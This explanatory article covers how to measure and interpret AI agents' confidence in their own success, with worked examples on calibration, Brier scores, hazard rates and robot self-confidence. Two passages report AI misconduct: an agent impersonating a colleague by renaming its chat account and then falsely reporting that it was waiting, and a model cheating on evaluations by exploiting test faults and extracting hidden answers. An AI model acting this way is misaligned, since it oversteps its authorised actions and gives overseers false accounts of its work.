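# Calibrated confidence reports from AI agents near the limits of their competence

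## What is a calibrated confidence report?

A confidence report is an AI agent's stated probability that it will succeed at a task, or that it will keep meeting some requirement while it works. The reports are calibrated if they match the agent's record, so it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Most current agents run on a language model. Calibrated reports would help people who hand work to agents decide whether to rely on the result, check it or do the job themselves.

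Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, begin with an example from software repair. An engineer has an error in an authentication service and is thinking of giving it to a coding agent. Before any code exists she asks how likely the repair is to work, and the answer is 72%. Halfway through the work it is 78%. With the patch complete it is 92%. She then asks for a hostile review, with instructions to look for trouble, and the figure is still 85%. The patch fails. (Strictly, the agent that makes the repair gives none of these estimates. They come from separate agents that run on the same underlying model and see different amounts of the work.)

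One failed patch does not prove any of the four estimates wrong. An agent that is right to say 92% will still fail about one time in twelve, so only its results over many tasks can show whether 92% was accurate. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates over many tasks, and those estimates were far too high on average.

The engineer's question also leaves out what counts as success. A requirement is a condition imposed on the agent's work, such as a correct result, a budget, a deadline, or a limit on which files or systems the agent may touch. A probability of success means little unless we know which requirements it covers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gave models software tasks and asked for the probability of solving each one within a budget of 70 tool calls (a tool call is one use of an outside program, such as a command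 or a file search). That probability covers two requirements, a correct patch and a limit on effort.

An agent's limit of competence is the point where its success rate falls below the required rate, so it depends on the requirement as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent correctly repairs 80% of bugs of a certain kind. Those bugs are inside the limit for someone who tests every patch and can tolerate one failure in five, but well outside it for someone who needs 99% repaired correctly. Confidence reports are most useful near the limit, because a person doesn't need one to rely on the agent for tasks far inside it or to decline its help with tasks far outside it.

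### From "I know" to "I succeed"

Research on how language models assess themselves dealt with questions before it dealt with actions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two probabilities. For P(True), the model produces an answer, sees it again as a proposal, and estimates the probability that it is correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model estimates, before answering, the probability that it knows the answer. The two can differ on the same question. If a model nearly always names Thomas Jefferson as the third president of the United States but this time answers "James Monroe", its P(IK) for the question should be high and its P(True) for that answer should be near zero.

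P(True) concerns a fact about the world, such as whether Monroe was the third president, and one could ask the same thing about a stranger's answer. P(IK) concerns the model, since a different model would get different questions right. To find the true P(IK) for each question, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer it 30 times, with the usual randomness in its output, and took the share of correct answers, so 20 correct answers give a P(IK) of about 0.67. This share is a success rate, and they concede in a footnote that "know" is a generous word for it. For example, a model that is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks whole numbers at random will be right about three times in four, which looks like a P(IK) of 0.75.

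A success rate is also what one wants from an agent, and Kaddour and colleagues generalised P(IK) accordingly. Their P(IS), for "I succeed", is

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{an agent built on model } M \text{ succeeds at task } t \mid \mathcal{I}),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ stands for whatever information is available at the moment of asking: the task description, the state of the code, a partial record of the work, a finished patch. Where P(IK) might concern the capital of France, P(IS) concerns whether a sequence of file edits, shell commands and test runs will end in a working repair. The probability has to cover the whole sequence, including steps that the agent has not chosen yet. A mistake early on may ruin everything after it, or the agent may notice it ten steps later and put it right.

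### Reports before, during and after a task

Because $\mathcal{I}$ grows as the work goes on, reports made at different times answer different questions and serve different decisions. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, an estimating agent that reports before the work can read the task and the code but cannot run or change anything, and its report bears on whether to start. During the work, the researchers ask for estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, where a low figure would be a reason to stop or call a person. Afterwards, the estimating agent sees the finished patch, and its report could be used to decide whether to merge the patch directly or send it to a human reviewer. Barkan and colleagues ask the working agent itself, after every tool call and again after it submits its answer.

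Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the difference down for a model that reasons at length before it answers. With $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the reasoning, $\hat{y}$ for the answer and $c = 1$ if the answer is correct, the two quantities are

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

A confidence report made before an attempt should equal the share of repeated attempts that succeed, while one made afterwards should reflect whether that particular attempt succeeded. If an agent solves a certain task on half of its attempts, it should report 50% in advance. Afterwards, it should ideally report close to 100% if the attempt succeeded and close to 0% if it failed.

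An agent's confidence can reasonably rise from 72% to 92% during a repair, since the agent may have found the fault. But calibrated reports cannot rise on average. If the early and late reports on the same set of attempts are both calibrated, the mean of each must equal the base rate, which is the share of those attempts that succeed, so the two means must be equal. An average rise of 20 points over several hundred repairs would therefore prove that at least one of the two sets of reports is miscalibrated, even without checking any outcomes.

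Getting a model to forecast before it attempts the task is also harder than it sounds. A model that reasons silently before replying can solve a short task in that hidden reasoning, and its supposed forecast then assesses work it has already done. Barkan and colleagues addressed this on single-step coding tasks by setting the reasoning budget of such models to zero.

### Calibration and discrimination

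Let $p_i$ be the confidence that an agent reports for task $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Perfect calibration means that

$$P(y = 1 \mid \text{reported confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition for image classifiers: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. The idea is older than neural networks and comes from the study of forecasters. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* states that if a forecaster gives each of many events a 30% probability, 30% of them should occur in the long run.

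No finite record can settle whether the equation holds, because too few tasks share exactly the same reported number. Researchers therefore sort the reports into groups of similar confidence and compare, within each group, the mean confidence with the success rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{success}(m) - \mathrm{confidence}(m)\,\bigr|,$$

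where group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ tasks. Zero is perfect. Guo and colleagues cut the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, so figures from different papers do not always compare exactly.

The ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident overall. If the agent's mean reported confidence is higher than the base rate, the difference is its overconfidence. Overconfidence is never larger than the ECE, and the two are equal when no group's confidence is below its success rate.

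Small samples inflate ECE. If ten tasks each have an 80% chance of success, the observed success rate will miss 80% by about ten points on average, through luck alone. An experiment with 100 tasks split into ten groups can therefore produce a noticeable ECE even for a perfectly calibrated agent. This matters for agents in particular because each data point requires a full attempt at a long task, so samples of 100, the size Kaddour and colleagues used, are fairly common.

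Calibration does not show whether an agent can tell the tasks it will complete from the ones it will fail. That ability is discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name comes from a way of plotting it, but the meaning is simple. Draw one successful task and one failed task at random, and ask how often the successful one had received the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

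$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{success}} > p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{success}} = p_{\text{failure}}).$$

An AUROC of 1 means that the agent reported higher confidence on every success than on every failure, and random numbers would score 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so halving them all would leave it unchanged, which is why Kadavath and colleagues call the measure "indifferent to calibration".

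### The Brier score

A single number that responds to both properties has existed since 1950, when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for the United States Weather Bureau. His worry was about incentives. Under the scoring schemes of the day a forecaster could often do better by studying the scheme than by studying the weather, and might end up forecasting something he did not expect. The score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

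$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so that his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.)

Suppose now that an agent's true chance of success is $q$ and that it reports $p$. Its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $p = q$, so the agent does best by stating its true probability. Brier thought that, with a little experience, forecasters would learn that anyone who wrote down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself".

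Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines it for rewards, which a forecaster wants to maximize. If $S(p, q)$ is the expected reward for reporting $p$ when the truth is $q$, the rule is proper when $S(q, q) \geq S(p, q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, and strictly proper when equality holds only at $p = q$. The negative of the Brier score is strictly proper.

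Plausible alternatives fail the test. If the penalty is the plain distance between report and outcome instead of its square, an agent whose true chance is 60% can expect a penalty of 0.48 if it reports 60% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. Training an agent on that penalty would teach it to exaggerate.

Brier scores are hard to compare across different sets of tasks, because the term $q(1-q)$ depends on the tasks and shrinks as they become very easy or nearly impossible. An agent that succeeds at 5% of its tasks and reports 5% every time scores about 0.05, which is a good score even though the agent has not distinguished the tasks it can do from those it can't. Kadavath and colleagues ran into this problem with small models on programming problems, where nearly all the programs were wrong and a low score was therefore easy to get. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when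 they refer to the same set of situations.

### Three reporters on the same hundred tasks

An invented example shows how the measures measure different things. An agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 60. The tasks fall into two groups of 50, and the agent succeeds at 40 in the first group and 20 in the second. Three reporters supply the confidence figures.

| Reporter | First group (40 of 50 succeed) | Second group (20 of 50 succeed) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
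|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| C | 90% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.285 |

A gives 60% every time and 60% of the tasks succeed, so the ECE is zero. Every comparison between a success and a failure is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

B's figures match the success rate in both groups, so the ECE is again zero. For the AUROC, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one success and one failure. In 1,200 of them (40 successes from the first group against 30 failures from the second), the success had the higher confidence. Another 1,000 pairs are ties within a group and count half. The AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71.

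C ranks the two groups in the same order as B, so it has the same AUROC, but its reported confidence is 10 points too high in the first group and 40 points too high in the second. The average gap is 25 points, which is also C's overconfidence, since it reports 85% on average and the base rate is 60%.

The algebra of the previous section also explains the Brier scores. In a group with confidence $p$ and success rate $q$, the mean score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. For B the first term is zero, leaving 0.16 and 0.24, with a mean of 0.20. For C the first term adds 0.01 and 0.16, so miscalibration alone raises the mean by 0.085. B's score is 0.04 better than A's because B distinguishes between the groups.

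The differences between A, B and C can affect how much someone earns by acting on them. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. On those terms, a task is worth attempting if its chance of success is above 50%. Someone who follows B attempts the first group, skips the second and earns 40 − 10 = 30 dollars. Someone who follows A attempts every task and earns 60 − 40 = 20 dollars. Someone who follows C does the same, because C's 80% is also above 50%.

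A's perfect ECE is therefore of little use to a person who has to choose tasks. Finlay and colleagues give the same warning about models that report their average accuracy for every question. Gneiting and Raftery make the point about weather forecasts that merely repeat the climate record, which are calibrated by construction but often not sharp enough to be useful. A's ECE also hides its overconfidence beyond the limit of competence. If the requirements demand a success rate of 50%, the second group lies beyond that limit. A is overconfident by 20 points there, but its underconfidence on the first group exactly cancels this in the total. An ECE taken over a mixed set of tasks can thus look excellent while the reports on the hard ones are badly wrong.

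C's figures look the worst, but they are more useful than A's. If the person has time for only 50 tasks, choosing the ones C ranks highest yields 40 successes, while a random choice under A would average 30. C's figures are also easy to correct once the outcomes are known. Reading "90%" as 80% and "80%" as 40% makes C's reports identical to B's. This is called recalibration, and its simplest form is a table of past success rates for each level of stated confidence. Such a table can't help A, because A gives every task the same figure. The correction assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones, as Guo and colleagues assume for all the methods they compare. If an agent moves on to harder work, it may succeed on fewer than 40% of the tasks it rates at "80%".

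## What must an agent estimate to say it will keep meeting its requirements?

Longer tasks are usually harder because each additional step is another chance to fail. An agent asked whether it will keep meeting a requirement therefore has to estimate its chance of getting through all the remaining steps. Suppose it has a 2% risk of making a fatal mistake at each step, regardless of what happened earlier. Its chance of completing a 50-step task is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. If it gets through the first 25 steps without a fatal mistake, its chance of finishing rises to $0.98^{25}$, or about 60%, because fewer steps remain, even though the agent is no more competent than when it started.

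Statisticians call the risk of failing at the next moment, given success so far, the hazard rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that AI agents have a constant hazard rate when the length of a task is measured by the time a person would need for it. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

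Ord took his data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which estimated each model's "50% time horizon", the human working time of tasks it completes half the time. The limit of competence depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, so an agent with an even chance at 12-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only up to about ten minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a somewhat steeper drop, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

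### A consistency test

The rule that calibrated reports on a fixed set of tasks cannot drift on average also holds for each single forecast. Let $p_t$ be the probability of success given everything the agent has learned by time $t$, written $\mathcal{I}_t$. The agent doesn't know what it will learn next, but the law of total probability fixes the average of what it will then believe:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{I}_t\,] = p_t.$$

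An agent that expects to be more confident in an hour should be more confident now. If the agent in the example above runs 1,000 tasks of 50 steps, about 603 will still be on track after 25 steps, and the other 397 will have failed. Its confidence should then be 60% for each task still on track and zero for each failed one. The mean is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, the same as its confidence at the start.

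The average has to include the failed tasks. If a researcher drops them, mean confidence jumps from 36% to 60%, and a perfectly calibrated agent may look inconsistent. Passing the test is weak evidence of calibration, because an agent that always reports 90% also passes. The test is useful mainly for catching agents whose confidence drifts mid-task, as happens with language-model agents in experiments.

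The 60% figure also depends on someone noticing each failure when it occurs. If failures stay invisible until the end, 25 steps without an alarm give the agent no information, and it should still report 36%.

Many failures stay hidden for a long time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to find where each error entered. The median entry point was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the error showed was 67% of the run's length. An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a deviation in only 31% of the runs. The exact positions are debatable because a language model annotated them, and in 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, it placed the origin earlier than the mistake people had marked as decisive.

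Suppose that 31% of the failures in the first half of our 50-step task have been detected by the halfway point. Of the 1,000 tasks, 603 are sound, 123 have visibly failed and 274 have failed undetected. An agent that has seen no alarm therefore has a 603/877, or 69%, chance of being on a sound run, and it must still get through the second half. It should report about 42%, well below 60%. The consistency test still works if the agent allows for hidden failures, since 877 tasks at 42% and 123 at zero again average 36%.

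Some of these errors went unnoticed only because no agent checked for them. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of the failed runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Agents could therefore have improved their mid-task reports by making better use of the existing record.

### Does the risk stay constant?

The halfway report also depends on how the risk changes during the task. A common generalisation of the constant-risk model is the Weibull curve, in which the probability of lasting until time $t$ is

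$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. The risk is constant if $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $k < 1$, and rises if $k > 1$. With the same 36% chance at the start, the shape makes a large difference later, even if every failure is visible at once:

| Risk during the task | $k$ | Confidence at the start | Confidence after half the task without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.6 | 36% | 71% |
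| Constant | 1 | 36% | 60% |
| Rises | 2 | 36% | 47% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changes his mind about the constant rate and accepts a reanalysis of the time-horizon data that put $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and below 1 for every model. He also warns that the data can't show which curve to use for very reliable work. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the curve in the original analysis, although the two fit about equally well. Someone who needs 99% reliability therefore doesn't know the agent's limit of competence to within a factor of ten.

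A falling risk in such data may come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If half of an agent's tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 5%, the average risk at the first step is 3%. After 25 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, and about 74% of the remaining tasks are easy ones. The average risk among the remaining tasks is then about 2% per step, even though the risk for each task has stayed the same.

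In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that time-horizon curves of the observed kind can't distinguish a risk that falls within each task from a mixture like this. Repeated runs can help distinguish them. If each task has a constant risk, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed exactly as often as one run of a two-hour task, given the same spread of difficulty at both lengths. If the risk falls within a task, the two-hour run succeeds more often than the pair does, and if the risk rises, it succeeds less often.

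In public records of repeated runs, Zhao found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely on the side of falling risk. For all five of the strongest models in an older data release, the intervals from runs launched at different times lay on the side of rising risk. In the newer release, three of five such intervals did, but none of ten did when the analysis kept only tasks that people were actually timed on. Even a clear result could mean that the agents' errors compound or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. I would treat the direction of the risk as unknown.

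An agent that can't tell easy tasks from hard ones doesn't need to know why the risk falls to make a calibrated forecast. In the mixture above, it should report 34% at the start and 65% after 25 good steps, because getting that far is evidence that the task is easy. The cause matters more to someone who wants to improve the agent.

### Step-by-step evidence

Human working time is a loose measure of how much an agent has to do, so it helps to control the number of steps directly. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine language models on four kinds of artificial task with 2 to 32 dependent steps. The study's "geometric law" is the constant-risk model. If each step succeeds with probability $r$, the per-step reliability, then $H$ steps succeed with probability $r^H$. The law fitted better than a straight line or a sudden cliff in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Since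 Mittal compared it only with those two alternatives, the result doesn't rule out a risk that gradually rises or falls.

The most agent-like task fits the law badly in places. The model had to follow a chain of links by making its own tool calls, and it could see each link only after inspecting the one before. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of trials with eight links. If the risk were constant, it would succeed in 0.87², or 76%, of trials with sixteen links, but it succeeded in only 13%. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, and none succeeded in more than a third of trials with sixteen. We can learn little about current agents from the exact figures, because the models are from an older generation and each success rate seems to come from only about 15 trials, since all the rates are close to multiples of one-fifteenth.

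Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, but this would be a poor basis for a forecast because it is not the chance that a typical agent gets its next step right. Putting 0.61 into the formula gives 0.61⁸, or 2%, for an eight-step task and practically zero for a hundred steps, while the study projects 42% and 24%. No single value of $r$ produces both projections. They look like averages over combinations of model and task with very different reliabilities. For example, if half of the combinations had a reliability of 0.99 and half had 0.23, the mean would be 0.61, but average success would be 46% at eight steps and 18% at a hundred.

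The share of correct steps falls from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal also infers from this that the risk rises within a run, but that doesn't follow. The hazard rate measures risk only among runs that have not yet failed, while these averages include runs that have. Agents in the study rarely recover from an error, so failed runs accumulate, and the share of correct steps will fall even if the risk of a first error never changes.

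In one result, success fell faster as tasks got longer when the software around the model shortened the record of earlier steps to save space. A forecast for a model is therefore incomplete unless it also accounts for this software, which controls what information the model receives.

### Several requirements at once

Now suppose the agent can fail in three ways instead of one. It must produce a correct result, keep to a budget and meet a deadline, and it meets each requirement with probability 0.9. If the three failures always occur together, 90% of attempts meet every requirement. If no two ever occur together, each failure affects a separate 10% of attempts, so only 70% meet every requirement. If the failures are independent, the figure is 0.9³, or 72.9%.

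More generally, if $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the probabilities of meeting the separate requirements,

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all met}) \;\le\; \min_i q_i .$$

If an agent has a 0.9 chance of meeting each of ten requirements, the joint probability of meeting them all can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Ten perfectly calibrated reports on separate requirements may therefore leave the joint probability largely unknown. It is higher when failures coincide. For example, an agent that gets stuck will probably overrun its budget, miss its deadline and deliver nothing useful. It is lower when meeting one requirement makes failing another more likely, as when an agent skips tests to meet a deadline and the on-time results are more likely to be wrong. It is safer to ask the agent for the joint probability and score that report against whether the attempt met every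 requirement.

Requirements also differ in when they apply. Wang and colleagues define a task by a desired outcome, conditions that must stay true, the actions the agent is authorised to take, and a budget. The outcome only has to be right at the end, so an agent can make a mistake in its code and fix it before then. Limits on authorised actions apply at every step, so an agent that breaches one can't make up for it by succeeding later.

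An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", asked somebody else the question, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent broke the limit on authorised actions as soon as it renamed the account. A prompt answer from the right person could still have allowed it to complete the task, but its reported probability of completing the task within that limit should have dropped to zero when it renamed the account.

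### Requirements nobody wrote down

The person who assigned that task might never have thought to forbid renaming accounts. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) describes why such gaps are hard to avoid in requirements for autonomous systems. The British Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. People learn what that means from examples and a driving test, but a machine needs something more explicit. In other cases, such as reading medical scans, the requirement may be little more than agreement with what an expert would do.

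An omission from the specification can bias a confidence report in either direction. If a requirement is missing, the report will tend to overstate the chance of meeting everything the person really wants, because each extra condition can only lower the joint probability. If an assumption about the world is missing, the report may be far too low. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that builds a controller from the written specification must cover the case where walls move and strike the robot, so it finds no controller that can comply. The task becomes possible once an engineer adds the assumption that walls stay still, which a human worker would take for granted.

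Requirements can also change during the life of a system, along with its surroundings and what people trust it to do. If an agent reports that it will keep meeting its requirements for a year, the report is ambiguous unless the agent specifies whether it means today's requirements or whatever people will want by then. In the second case, the agent must also forecast what its users will want.

What counts as success can move the measured limit of competence by more than a factor of twenty. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the 50% time horizon under three treatments of these attempts:

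| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its test suite. The difference between the rows still matters for confidence reports. On a 40-hour task, such an agent might report a perfectly calibrated 75% chance of passing the tests, but that figure could be far too high for a customer who wants the work done by permitted means. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a written ban may change the agent's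 behaviour as well as the scoring.

### Checking requirements during operation

Engineers of self-adaptive software have worked for many years on keeping systems compliant with their requirements. Such software changes its own settings while it runs, for example when a component fails. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, insist that requirements must hold before, during and after each change, and that some of the checking therefore has to happen during operation. Checking at that stage also leaves fewer possibilities to check, because many quantities that designers could only guess at are known by then.

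Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, built a method called ENTRUST on this idea and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle that gathers data about the ocean. The vehicle can't talk to its operators during a mission, and its sensors may slow down or fail. A controller can change its speed and switch each sensor on or off. It has four requirements:

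- R1: take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled.
- R2: use at most 120 joules on the sensors over the same distance.
- R3: among the configurations that satisfy R1 and R2, choose the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy use and travel time.
- R4: if the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, reduce the speed to zero.

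For each sensor, the controller keeps a Markov model, a diagram of possible states with a rate or probability for each move between them. The model includes how fast the sensor takes measurements, how likely each measurement is to be accurate at a given speed, and how much energy it uses. When a sensor's rate changes, the controller updates the model, and a probabilistic model checker (a program that calculates what such a model implies) works out the expected measurements and energy use for the available configurations. The controller discards those that break R1 or R2 and picks the one that uses the least energy from the rest. It then switches on the sensors it needs, switches off the others and adjusts the speed.

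An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. One sensor takes 5 measurements a second, of which 90% are accurate, and each measurement uses 3 joules. At 2 metres per second the vehicle covers 10 metres in 5 seconds, so the controller predicts 22.5 accurate measurements and an energy use of 75 joules, which meets both requirements. If the sensor slows to 4 measurements a second, the expected number of accurate measurements falls to 18 and R1 fails. Slowing the vehicle to 1.6 metres per second brings the number back to 22.5, as long as accuracy does not get worse, but the journey takes longer.

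The fail-safe R4, by contrast, doesn't depend on the sensors' rates, so Calinescu and colleagues could verify it before deployment by checking every path through a model of the controller. They can therefore promise that the controller will order a stop in time, even when they can't promise that it will find a configuration that satisfies R1 and R2. Stopping prevents the vehicle from travelling on without adequate measurements, but it also halts the mission.

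These checks do not yet amount to a confidence report. The formal version of R1 concerns the expected number of accurate measurements, and many stretches can fall short of 20 even when the average is above it. In the invented example, with an average of 22.5 and the random timing that the model assumes, more than a quarter of the 10-metre stretches would have fewer than 20. An operator may instead need the probability that the vehicle will meet R1 on the next stretch. ENTRUST can handle requirements about probabilities. For a currency-trading system, Calinescu and colleagues required each run of the workflow to finish successfully with probability at least 0.9.

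The quality of the results depends on the quality of the models and requirements. ENTRUST assumes that the vehicle itself works as specified and that R1 to R4 are the right requirements. It also relies on engineers who can describe a sensor with a few rates and probabilities, and nobody has a comparable model of a coding agent working on an unfamiliar repository.

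## How do robots and other model-based systems assess their own competence?

A robot that has a model of its task can simulate the task repeatedly and count how often it succeeds. Roboticists call the resulting self-assessment "machine self-confidence", a term that Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues introduced in 2015 for a display that alerted operators to gaps in a machine's planning and perception. Experts had to set the display's values by hand, judging in advance how confident the machine should be in each situation. In 2016 Aitken, Ahmed and colleagues proposed that the machine compute its own score from several factors.

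Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, built on that proposal, which they call FaMSeC. They describe an overall score from −1, where some aspect of the task lies completely outside the machine's limits of competence, to +1, where every aspect lies well inside them. They chose this scale only "for the sake of discussion", and the later work concentrates on the separate factors.

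### The five factors

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. Its running example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck's software represents the problem as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and the rewards for good and bad results. A program called a solver turns this description into a policy, which specifies what to do in every state the truck may reach.

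| Factor | Question about the truck | Can the truck answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How good are the likely results of this delivery? | Yes, by simulation |
| Solver quality | Is the policy about as good as one from a stronger solver? | Yes, by comparing simulated rewards |
| Model quality | Do events on the road match the model's predictions? | Partly, once it has records of real trips |
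| Alignment quality | Do the states and rewards represent what the supervisor wants? | Only in part |
| Past experience | What do earlier trips, by this truck or others, suggest? | Not yet |

Solver quality matters because a truck rarely has time to find the best possible policy. Israelsen and colleagues compare the truck's solver with a "trusted" one that has more computing time. Running the trusted solver on every new map would take too long, so they trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict the rewards the trusted solver would earn. The solver quality score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the two solvers do equally well.

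A solver that does well on one map may do badly on another. On a network with 13 intersections, solvers that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead performed about as well as the trusted solver. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and solvers that looked 7 or 10 moves ahead did very badly. A solver that looked only one move ahead did better, possibly because the others detected enough danger to delay and incurred a penalty for each step of delay.

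The remaining factors are harder to compute because they concern the model itself. For alignment quality, existing techniques can help test whether the rewards rank outcomes as the supervisor would, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that tests whether the model covers all of the supervisor's goals. Past experience would help with changes that the model leaves out. For example, if fuel becomes expensive, the gang may stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush where escape is difficult, and another company's drivers might discover this before the truck's designers do.

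The factors also depend on one another. In one simulation, the solver stopped before it had found a good policy, and the outcome score fell to −1 on a map where a finished policy did well. The score was correct, because the truck would have failed with the unfinished policy, but a supervisor who saw only that score might have blamed the map. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting solver quality alongside the outcome score.

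### How to compute the outcome score

The calculation has four steps:

1. A person chooses an outcome $z$ to measure, with higher values better, and sets a minimum acceptable value $z^*$.
2. The software simulates the task many times under the robot's policy. The results give an estimated distribution of outcomes, $\hat f(z)$.
3. It calculates the average surplus above the standard and the average shortfall below it. These are the upper and lower partial moments:

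$$\mathrm{UPM} = \int_{z^*}^{\infty} (z - z^*)\,\hat f(z)\,dz, \qquad \mathrm{LPM} = \int_{-\infty}^{z^*} (z^* - z)\,\hat f(z)\,dz.$$

4. It converts the two averages into a score between −1 and 1:

$$I_O = \frac{\mathrm{UPM}^k - \mathrm{LPM}^k}{\mathrm{UPM}^k + \mathrm{LPM}^k},$$

where $k$ controls how sharply the score changes around zero. With $k = 1$, the score is simply the average margin divided by the average size of the margin, ignoring its sign.

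In the doughnut example, the truck earns 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 100 for each step on the way and loses 1,000 if the gang catches it. A standard of zero points means arriving within ten steps without being caught. On one map, 10,000 simulated runs ended in capture slightly more often than in delivery, and the score was negative. The policy was the best possible for that map, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the task. The same kind of truck scored higher on maps with more escape routes.

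In an invented example, a customer wants a parcel within 30 minutes and can choose between two delivery robots. The outcome is the number of minutes to spare, and the standard is zero.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| On-time runs in simulation | 8 of 10, each 5 minutes early | 4 of 10, each 20 minutes early |
| Late runs in simulation | 2 of 10, each 20 minutes late | 6 of 10, each 2 minutes late |
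| Probability of arriving on time | 80% | 40% |
| UPM | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| LPM | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Outcome score ($k = 1$) | 0 | 0.74 |

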